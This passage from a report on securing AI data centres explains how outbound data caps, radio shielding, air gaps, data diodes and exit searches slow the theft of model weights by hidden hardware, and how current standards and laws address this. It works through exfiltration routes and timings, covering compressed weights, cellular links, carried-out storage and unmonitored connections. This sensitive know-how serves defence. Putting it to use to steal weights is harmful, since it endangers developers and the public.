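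Thiergart and colleagues require a cap on everything leaving a weight enclave, and they want it to hold even if nobody detects the attempt. They leave the speed to the operator. An operator who wanted a one-terabyte model to take at least two years to leave would need

$$r = \frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 127 \text{ kbit/s}.$$

The cap has to sit at the boundary, beyond every cable where a device might be. A limit in a server's own software doesn't restrict an in-line device on the server's cable, because the device adds its frames after the server has sent its own. A link that physically can't exceed the cap is safer than a fast router with a low speed setting, which an attacker could change. The capping unit is itself an approved in-line device, so the operator should test it on delivery as carefully as any other.

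Data can still come in quickly, but most network connections send acknowledgements back to the sender. An incoming transfer at 1 gigabit per second can produce more than 10 megabits per second of them, over a thousand times what an outgoing cap of 10 kilobits per second allows. Large deliveries of training data therefore need a transfer method that works without replies, or must be brought in on physical drives.

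Operators can do a lot to stay within a low cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, and processing results there before sending them out. For example, the enclave could remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out.

A rule about which messages may leave can support the cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving an inference server match a request that came in. A hidden device then can't start a transfer by itself, so the thief needs an outside accomplice to send requests, and the operator can check the identity of everyone who sends them. The device might still hide data inside genuine answers, so the paper combines this rule with traffic monitoring.

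### Where the size advantage shrinks

The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that operators need other controls where it does not hold.

A limit of 10 kilobits per second is comfortable for a research team that works with text. At about six bytes per word, it allows roughly 200 words per second, enough for 50 people to read continuously. The SL5 draft standard is intended mainly for a similar use, by a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from that research than from selling access to the model.

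#### Services with heavy output

The assumption is much weaker for a popular chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. That is around 600 gigabytes of text, so a connection just large enough for this daily output could transmit a one-terabyte model in under two days.

This overstates the danger in two ways. First, the words came from the whole company. If ten sites shared the work equally, each could have a cap a tenth as high, and the theft would take about 17 days. Second, a thief who used all the capacity would cut off customers, and staff would soon investigate. The thief would do better to use only the gap between normal traffic and the cap. If a single cap for the whole service were 20% above steady traffic, that gap would be about 11 megabits per second, and the theft would take a little over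 eight days.

Compression can help the defender because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out, text generally compresses better than weights. If the operator could shrink the answers tenfold and lower the cap to match, the eight days would become nearly three months. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind the strictest limit. That model would answer only a weaker model's questions, a few bits at a time, and the weaker model would write the full reply to the customer.

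Output is harder to limit when it includes pictures and video, because a single video stream at 5 megabits per second needs enough capacity to carry the model out in 18.5 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) proposes separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output, and limiting the connection between them. The language model could then send a short description to an image generator outside the enclave. The image generator's weights would have weaker protection, which the operator may be willing to accept.

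#### Compressed and partial copies

A thief can compress the weights too, and may put up with slow unpacking and some loss of quality that a company selling the model might not accept. As the last row of the table above shows, tenfold compression would cut the time needed to take the weights out at 10 kilobits per second from 25 years to 2.5. An operator should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful, not the size of the file on disk. With tenfold compression, the cap needed for a two-year delay falls from 127 to about 13 kilobits per second.

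*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also considers making weights harder to compress and adding hidden marks that would help investigators trace a stolen copy. The marks might discourage a company from using stolen weights, but they would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service that ran the model in secret.

Part of a model is usually worth much less than the whole, because every layer depends on the one before it. But a thief who already has an earlier version may need only the changes. A thief can also collect different parts from different enclaves. If ten enclaves held the same model and each had a 10-kilobit cap, devices in all ten could together remove it in 2.5 years. An operator with several enclaves should add up their caps before working out how long a theft would take.

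A cap on data rate does little to protect small assets. At 10 kilobits per second, a hidden device could send out four megabytes of source code in under an hour and a 256-bit encryption key in about a fortieth of a second. If the thief has obtained an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere and the key opens it, the cap has not protected the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect a model's outputs, since a rival could use them to train an imitation, but a cap has to let outputs through.

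### Exits that the cap does not cover

All of these calculations assume that stolen data leaves through the capped boundary. A hidden device may have another way out.

A device with its own mobile connection at 50 megabits per second could send the one-terabyte model in about 44 hours. The network cap would not slow this transfer, however low it was, just as the banks' firewalls did not block the criminals' mobile modems. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated radio leakage of small models from a simulated wireless gadget, but not from anything like a data-centre server.

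A hidden device doesn't need to transmit data if it can store the data until someone carries the device out. One terabyte fits on a memory card, and carrying that card out of the building in an hour is equivalent to a connection of 2.2 gigabits per second.

| Way out | Time for a 1 TB model | Main control | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capped boundary | 25 years at 10 kbit/s | The cap itself | Keys and code are small enough to get through |
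| A forgotten network connection | 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s | Remove it, or cap it as well | Nobody knows that it exists |
| The device's own mobile link | 44 hours at 50 Mbit/s | Radio shielding and a ban on wireless equipment | Gaps in the shield |
| Storage carried out by hand | The length of the walk | Searches at exits, and control of discarded parts | Small objects, or guards who cooperate |

A cap on data leaving through the main boundary provides little protection until somebody has traced every cable that leaves the enclave. Data could bypass the cap through a forgotten connection, such as one on a management network or a line that a contractor uses to monitor the cooling.

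#### Radio shielding and wireless bans

A shielded room or rack is a closed metal box that weakens radio signals passing through its walls. Engineers measure the effect in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts the power tenfold. The most data that a radio channel can carry is

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the width of the channel in hertz, $S$ the power of the received signal and $N$ the power of the noise. A channel 10 megahertz wide with a signal 31 times stronger than the noise can carry 50 megabits per second. Shielding reduces $S$:

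| Shielding | Most the channel can carry | Time for a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 Mbit/s | 44 hours |
| 20 dB | 3.9 Mbit/s | 24 days |
| 40 dB | 45 kbit/s | 5.7 years |
| 60 dB | 450 bit/s | 570 years |

An ordinary mobile connection would fail well before the last row. But a stronger transmitter or a closer receiver would cancel some of the benefit. A shield is also limited by its weakest seam, and it needs doors that open and inlets for air and power.

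Thiergart and colleagues require shielding around the whole Red Zone, the guarded area that contains the weight enclave, and shielded racks for the systems that process protected models. The racks would follow an NSA specification, but they haven't decided whether operators need to meet it in full. They also want power-conditioning equipment, so that nobody can extract information from the power lines.

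The wireless ban supports the shielding by making a hidden transmitter easier to notice. With no permitted transmitters in the hall, there are no phone signals to mask it, and any signal should be investigated. The receivers that detect these signals should be inside the shield, where the signals are strong. Although they don't transmit, they would still need an exception to the ban, as radio tamper sensors would.

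A data centre that bans wireless devices may still contain them. According to SC Media's *How hackers are trying to attack AI data centers using wireless devices*, many data centres contain several kinds of wireless equipment besides Wi-Fi without their operators knowing. The article summarises a webcast that included an executive from Bastille Networks, which sells wireless monitoring, and gives no count. The claim is still plausible, because manufacturers put radios in many products whose buyers never use the wireless features.

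#### Searches at exits

Shielding doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a memory card, so an operator who searches people for hidden modules on the way in also needs to search them for storage on the way out. Someone has to come back for the device, so the exit search gives guards a second chance to find it if they missed it on the way in.

Recorded data could also leave the site inside failed switches, network cards and optical modules, which often go back to the supplier. The safest policy is to destroy such parts on site and give up the warranty refund. If that costs too much, as it may for expensive accelerators, the operator could at least remove or erase any storage and have a second person check the part before it leaves.

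### Air gaps and one-way links

An air gap goes further than a cap by leaving out the network connection altogether. Thiergart and colleagues require one around the whole SL5 network, which can include offices and other sites joined by encrypted links but has no connection to the internet. They also call the weight enclaves inside it air-gapped, although each enclave has a narrow connection to the rest of the network, through which it accepts requests and returns answers subject to the cap. A device in an enclave would still have to get its data through the cap and then find a way out of the wider network.

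People who work behind an air gap still need new data and software. A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. It typically has a transmitter at one end of a fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can reverse it. An inward-pointing diode lets the operator bring in training data at high speed without giving a hidden device inside a return path. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to add redundant data that lets the receiver repair losses.

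An inference service needs an outward link as well as an inward one, because its answers have to leave. A second diode pointing outwards would stop anyone from sending commands in through the outward link, but a thief could still use that link to send weights out, so it also needs a cap on the data it carries.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building designed from the start around these ideas, for running finished models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses data diodes, and passes data between the parts using protocols that have been mathematically proved correct. Each component has only the features it needs, which leaves fewer places for a flaw or an unexpected connection.

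In return, RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions rule the design out for most commercial services. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a slightly surprising choice, since people dealing with a disaster may need a service that is easy to reach and quick to change.

Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, describe similar restrictions in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They began with the losses that a data centre must avoid and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting service tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software on custom equipment, has no networking, and needs very few people or deliveries on site. They saw limited benefit in adding controls to general-purpose equipment.

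Each of these choices makes it harder to steal data with a hidden device. Fixed software makes outgoing traffic more predictable, so anything unusual stands out. Fewer deliveries and staff mean fewer chances to bring a device in or carry its memory out. A service that tolerates delay can send its answers in batches over a slow link, so it doesn't need spare capacity for busy periods, which a thief could use at night.

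RAND says developers can build such a centre today with proven technology. This is a large change from 2024, when it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, though the new design covers only inference and gives up a lot of convenience. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototypes. The case for the design's security will rest on engineering arguments alone until somebody builds a centre and lets skilled attackers try to get data out.

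### Training across several sites

Caps on outbound data cause the most trouble for training, because sites that share a training run have to exchange gradients about as large as the model. A cap that allows a full gradient out once a day also allows a copy of the weights out in about a day.

Suppose that each site sends data equal to a fraction $c$ of the model's size, $n$ times a day. The cap has to allow at least that much, so a thief who could use all of it would need

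$$T = \frac{1}{n \times c} \text{ days}.$$

With one full exchange a day, $T$ is one day. If researchers could compress a daily exchange to a thousandth of the model's size, $T$ would rise to 1,000 days. With 100 such exchanges a day, it would fall to ten days. Caps are therefore compatible with distributed training only if the sites exchange little data, and rarely. At 10 kilobits per second, an enclave can send 108 megabytes a day, about a ten-thousandth of a one-terabyte model.

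Thiergart and colleagues resolve the conflict in favour of security by requiring anything too large for the cap to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Each enclave also has to fit in one facility.

A courier can carry a lot of data but can't make the trip often. If a training run updates its weights every ten seconds, sites that compare results once a day will each make 8,640 updates in between, and their weights will diverge. Reinforcement learning may be less affected, because much of the work is generating answers, which are small. But the sites that generate them would have to use the previous day's weights, whereas the system in *fabric-lib* delivers new ones in 1.3 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule.

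The drives also give data a way out that isn't capped. A single case can hold the whole model, so anyone who can both arrange a shipment and obtain the key can steal it all at once. The key should travel separately from the drives, and nobody should be able to approve a shipment alone.

The alternative is one very large site with enough electricity for the entire run. Such a site may be hard to find in a country the developer trusts. IAPS expects that energy and permitting limits will push many AI data centres outside the West, and it considers data centres outside the West especially vulnerable.

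These limits would make exploratory research much slower, even at a single site. The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so all code has to pass testing and be signed before it runs there. People who study a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights and produce large volumes of measurements, but only a summary of those measurements could leave. A developer in a close race might well decide that the delay is worse than the risk of theft.

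### Caps in use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the best-documented cap. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it announced "preliminary" controls on the data leaving the secure systems that hold its model weights. The company called the measure experimental and more unusual than most of the other protections it had introduced. It didn't state the maximum transfer rate or what hardware or software enforced it, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

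Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove a model before somebody noticed. This goal is less demanding than the one in the SL5 draft because it depends on detection. A limit of 10 megabits per second might satisfy it if staff reliably noticed unusual traffic within a week. The protections were not meant to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Those are the attackers most likely to hide hardware in a cluster.

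Anthropic reported that setting any limit, even a high one, improved its staff's ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because they had to find out what data was leaving and why. It also described the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually become necessary.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic as a company that uses such limits to provide strong guarantees against theft. That claim goes further than Anthropic's own description. Other developers may have undisclosed limits.

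A cap on outbound data is harder to verify in a rented data centre, because the owner of the building controls the cables. In an online discussion of the post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, someone replying on Anthropic's behalf said the company extends the same protections to all its cloud environments. A critic then asked whether even senior executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon would be unable to extract the weights. A developer that rents its servers can ask for a cap in the contract, but unless it can inspect the hardware that enforces the cap and trace the cables around it, it has to trust the landlord that there is no other way out.

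## What standards and AI developers require

Nearly every defence against an in-line device is voluntary. As of December 2026, no US law appears to require a private AI developer to encrypt its back-end fabric, search its cables or cap its outbound traffic. Some federal contractors must follow security controls that relate to all three, but these controls give contractors so much discretion that one could comply and still miss a device on a cable.

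### NIST SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and many other US security documents build on it. Federal agencies must apply it to their own systems. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, contractors must also implement it under federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. FedRAMP approval covers a defined system, so a developer that sells a chatbot to an agency might have to protect the servers behind it but not a separate training cluster.

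Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce the device-authentication control, which requires an organisation to identify and authenticate devices of its choosing before they connect. NIST mentions 802.1X as one way to do this, and hardware addresses as a way to identify devices. It lets the organisation decide how strong the authentication should be. It also lets the organisation limit the control to a few types of device, because authenticating everything is difficult on a large network. An operator that uses 802.1X with certificates on every port meets the control, but an in-line device can pass even that check.

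Three other controls leave similar room:

- For data in transit, the organisation chooses whether to prevent disclosure, detect changes or do both. NIST's examples are TLS and IPsec, which can protect data from an in-line device but don't authenticate every frame on a link.
- For inspections, the organisation chooses which components to examine and whether to do so at random, at intervals or when something looks suspicious. NIST's explanation concerns components that have left areas the organisation controls. That fits a delivered server better than a cable that has been in the same hall since construction.
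- For stolen data, the organisation must prevent exfiltration and test whether it can. NIST suggests looking for unusual traffic, among other methods, but sets no maximum data rate.

SP 800-53 also has a control for automatically detecting unauthorised hardware. Operators often use software that scans the network for unknown machines, but an in-line device doesn't need its own network address, so the scan could easily miss it.

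### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

Commercial customers are more likely to ask a data centre for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's own controls meet a set of broad criteria. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the system a company uses to manage security risks. The company decides which of the standard's listed controls apply and must justify any it leaves out.

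One ISO control covers protecting cables from interception. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, suggests regular sweeps and physical inspections for unauthorised devices attached to cables that serve sensitive systems. This addresses in-line devices more directly than the NIST controls do, but it is only advice. A certificate doesn't show that anyone has inspected the cables, so a customer would need to ask for the inspection records.

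### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines whether widely used standards suit AI training. The think tank surveyed three general NIST documents (the Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. It looked at what each assumes about a network's layout, where defenders can enforce rules and what they can see, and then at where those assumptions fail in a single-owner, single-tenant data centre that trains frontier models.

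Its main finding is that nobody designed these standards for AI training, although many of their controls are still useful. Several of the gaps it identifies would help somebody who had hidden a device:

- Traditional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Most training traffic moves between machines inside, where the fabric has no suitable points for inspecting it.
- An attacker who takes over part of the management network may be able to spread across the cluster.
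- Only a few companies make the main AI hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
- Existing standards don't adequately cover the protection of checkpoints.
- Ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

The analysis compares documents with a typical training cluster, so it can't show how often certified data centres are vulnerable. It also excludes inference and shared buildings, although many developers rent servers and all of them run inference. The lack of inspection points matters less for in-line devices than for other threats, because encryption between endpoints works without inspection points.

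The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and writing an overlay, a supplement that specifies details the controls leave open and adds requirements for a particular setting. Until the overlay is ready, the Foundation wants operators to give checkpoint storage and management networks some of their strongest protection. An overlay makes sense for in-line devices because SP 800-53 already has most of the relevant controls and mainly lacks instructions for applying them to a cluster's cables.

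### NIST's draft SP 800-239

NIST began work on AI data centres with SP 800-239, the draft by Guo and Tomlinson. It responds to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft analyses threats and suggests general solutions, but contains no controls that an operator could comply with. For supercomputers, NIST also published a threat analysis first, followed by an overlay on SP 800-53. Guo and Tomlinson intend to draw on both supercomputer documents when they develop guidelines for AI data centres.

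The draft covers the computing environment, which means access, management, computation and data storage. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Guo and Tomlinson don't name that initiative or give a date for it.

An in-line device falls partly between the two. It enters through the building, a delivery or an employee, which the other initiative covers, but then attacks traffic inside the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states target servers, accelerators and networking equipment to install backdoors, and that trusted staff could steal models. But their solutions don't include searching for altered hardware, and they don't mention 802.1X or MACsec. They also warn that attackers could intercept data through virtual networking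 software or on connections between data centres, but don't discuss devices on the cables inside a hall.

Some of their general recommendations would still help. They mention end-to-end encryption when discussing regulated data, and suggest that some high-security data centres could limit the rate of traffic through their gateways. They also recommend confidential computing and zero trust, an approach in which every user, device and application must keep proving its identity. They claim that zero trust prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing a model, but this is too strong for an in-line device, which can forward each proof of identity unchanged. Zero trust would stop the device from reading or altering traffic only if the operator also used keys from the identity checks to protect that traffic.

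NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. In late August, the draft's web page listed no later version and no associated families of SP 800-53 controls. No revision or collection of comments appears to have become public by December. The final guidelines could close the gap by requiring encryption inside the data hall, if the related initiative requires someone to inspect the cables.

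### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 draft standard is already an overlay on SP 800-53, and it is much more specific than NIST's draft, but the SL5 Task Force can't require anyone to follow it. The standard is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

The first version of Thiergart and colleagues' draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. It applies the device-authentication control to accelerators inside weight enclaves. Switches, storage servers and management controllers would depend on existing government requirements, which a later version is meant to incorporate. The draft mentions 802.1X only in NIST's explanation of the original control, and it doesn't mention MACsec at all. An operator could therefore follow this version closely and still leave its management network open to an in-line device.

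| Document | Unapproved devices | Frame-level protection | Physical inspection | Outbound limits | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Authenticate chosen devices before they connect; 802.1X is an example | Protect data in transit; no specific requirement for frames | Chosen components, at random, at intervals or on suspicion | Prevent exfiltration and test for it; no data rate | Federal agencies and some contractors |
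| ISO/IEC 27001 | Controls that the company selects | Encryption rules that the company selects | Cable protection; sweeps appear only in the guidance | Measures against data leaks; no data rate | Nobody by law, but customers may demand it |
| SOC 2 | The company's own controls | The company's own controls | The company's own controls | The company's own controls | Nobody by law, but customers may demand it |
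| Draft SP 800-239 | Continuous authentication, in general terms | End-to-end encryption, in general terms | Nothing specific | Optional rate limits at gateways | Nobody |
| SL5 draft standard | Accelerators authenticate one another; no wireless devices | Accelerators encrypt their links and detect changes | Critical hardware before use and periodically; no set interval | A hardware cap; the operator chooses the rate | Nobody |

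### Laws that apply already

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule. It requires developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code includes regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people and devices, though developers can choose other measures that achieve the same aim. An inspection could also be only a walk through the hall, which would not find an altered optical module.

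California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own published policy. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer that promises little about hardware has few obligations in that area.

Federal rules in the US mostly concern who owns, supplies and uses a data centre. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide from the law firm WilmerHale, lists reviews of foreign investment, the Justice Department's Data Security Program and export controls. The Federal Communications Commission also restricts certain foreign-made equipment. These rules may keep some hostile investors and suppliers away, but they don't require anyone to check the cables for unauthorised hardware.

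### What AI developers promise

Anthropic has published unusually specific commitments. The protections it announced in 2025 include limits on outbound data and a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. But they do not cover attacks by the states and insiders most likely to hide hardware in a cluster.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security comparable to RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Security at that level should include some protection against hidden hardware. But outsiders can't tell from this recommendation which links the company encrypts or how often it inspects them. OpenAI's 2025 framework described measures such as layered defences and supply-chain security in similarly general terms. Developers often revise these frameworks, so their commitments may become stronger or weaker. The system cards they publish with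 new models mostly report model tests and usually give little detail about the data centre.

Security staff from several developers helped with the SL5 draft standard. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy, among others, but add that those named don't necessarily endorse the whole document. Their involvement shows that developers take the problem seriously, but it doesn't commit them to anything.

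There is much less evidence about what developers do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices at frontier AI organisations don't reach SL5, and that this probably won't change before AI can automate AI research. The institute runs the task force, so it has an interest in pointing out the shortfall, but RAND and Nevo reached similar conclusions about existing facilities.

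No developer appears to have published an independent test of whether its staff could find a hidden device. A useful account of such a test would include who carried it out, which networks it covered, and how many dummy devices the staff found. Developers could also publish the share of their links that reject unencrypted traffic, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

### Should the rules be binding?

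The best argument for binding rules is that a developer bears the full burden of slowing down to secure its cluster but only part of the harm if someone steals the model. Other people could be harmed if the thief used the model for cyberattacks or weapons research. A developer in a close race might also reasonably fear that a competitor would skip the same precautions, and a rule that applied to both would reduce that fear.

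Another reason for rules is that many SL5 measures take years to prepare. If governments wait for a confirmed theft, the necessary equipment may not exist. A common requirement could also give the few companies that make AI hardware a clear reason to build that equipment.

#### Cost and delay

The main cost of inspecting cables would probably be delay. The full sweep of 300,000 cables described earlier takes 20,000 person-hours, or about $2 million at an assumed $100 an hour. If 100 inspectors worked eight hours a day, they would need 25 days. If all 100,000 accelerators sat idle in the meantime, at an assumed value of $2 an hour each, the lost computing time would be worth

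$$100{,}000 \times \$2 \times 24 \times 25 = \$120 \text{ million}.$$

An operator could avoid most of this loss by inspecting each row as builders finish it. A rule that allowed inspections in stages would therefore cost far less than one that required a single sweep before the cluster could start.

The shielded racks in the SL5 draft standard would have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Requiring them in every AI data centre would be hard to justify, since many models are not valuable enough for a state to make its most determined efforts to steal them. A sensible rule would apply the most expensive measures only to the most capable models.

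#### Rules that go out of date

Newman argues in *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development* that technology changes too quickly for regulations to specify equipment designs or operating procedures. She thinks policymakers should instead refer to standards that industry experts have agreed on, for example when they issue permits or buy services.

The history of 802.1X supports her concern. If a 2003 law had required 802.1X on every port, operators would have had to pay for a check that an in-line device could pass. Legislators could instead specify the result, for example that nobody without the right key can read or alter traffic that carries model weights, and let operators choose between MACsec, encryption between endpoints and newer methods.

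Relying on industry standards is also difficult because, according to Guo and Tomlinson, there is a lack of established standards specifically for AI data centre security. A law that referred to today's certifications would add little protection against in-line devices.

#### Secrecy about defences

Developers also have good reasons not to publish everything about their security. An attacker who knew the inspection schedule could remove a device beforehand, and one who knew where the sensors were could try to avoid them. A regulator that collected such details from every developer would become an attractive target itself.

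These reasons justify keeping the details secret, but not the requirements. Good encryption protects traffic even when the attacker knows which method the operator uses, and the US government publishes its inspection rules for cables that carry classified information. Assessors could examine the records at the developer's site and publish only whether the developer passed, although the public would then have to trust the assessors.

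#### Rules through government contracts

Governments could also set requirements through their contracts, without passing a new law. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* says the final version of SP 800-239 may enter federal procurement this way, as SP 800-53 did. The law firm that published the paper helps companies comment on NIST drafts, and it wants the final text to leave operators enough flexibility.

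Government contracts would be quicker to change than laws and would affect only the developers that sought them. But they would need to cover the clusters where developers train and store their models, as well as the servers that answer government requests. Otherwise, a thief could take the same weights from a training cluster that the contract didn't protect.
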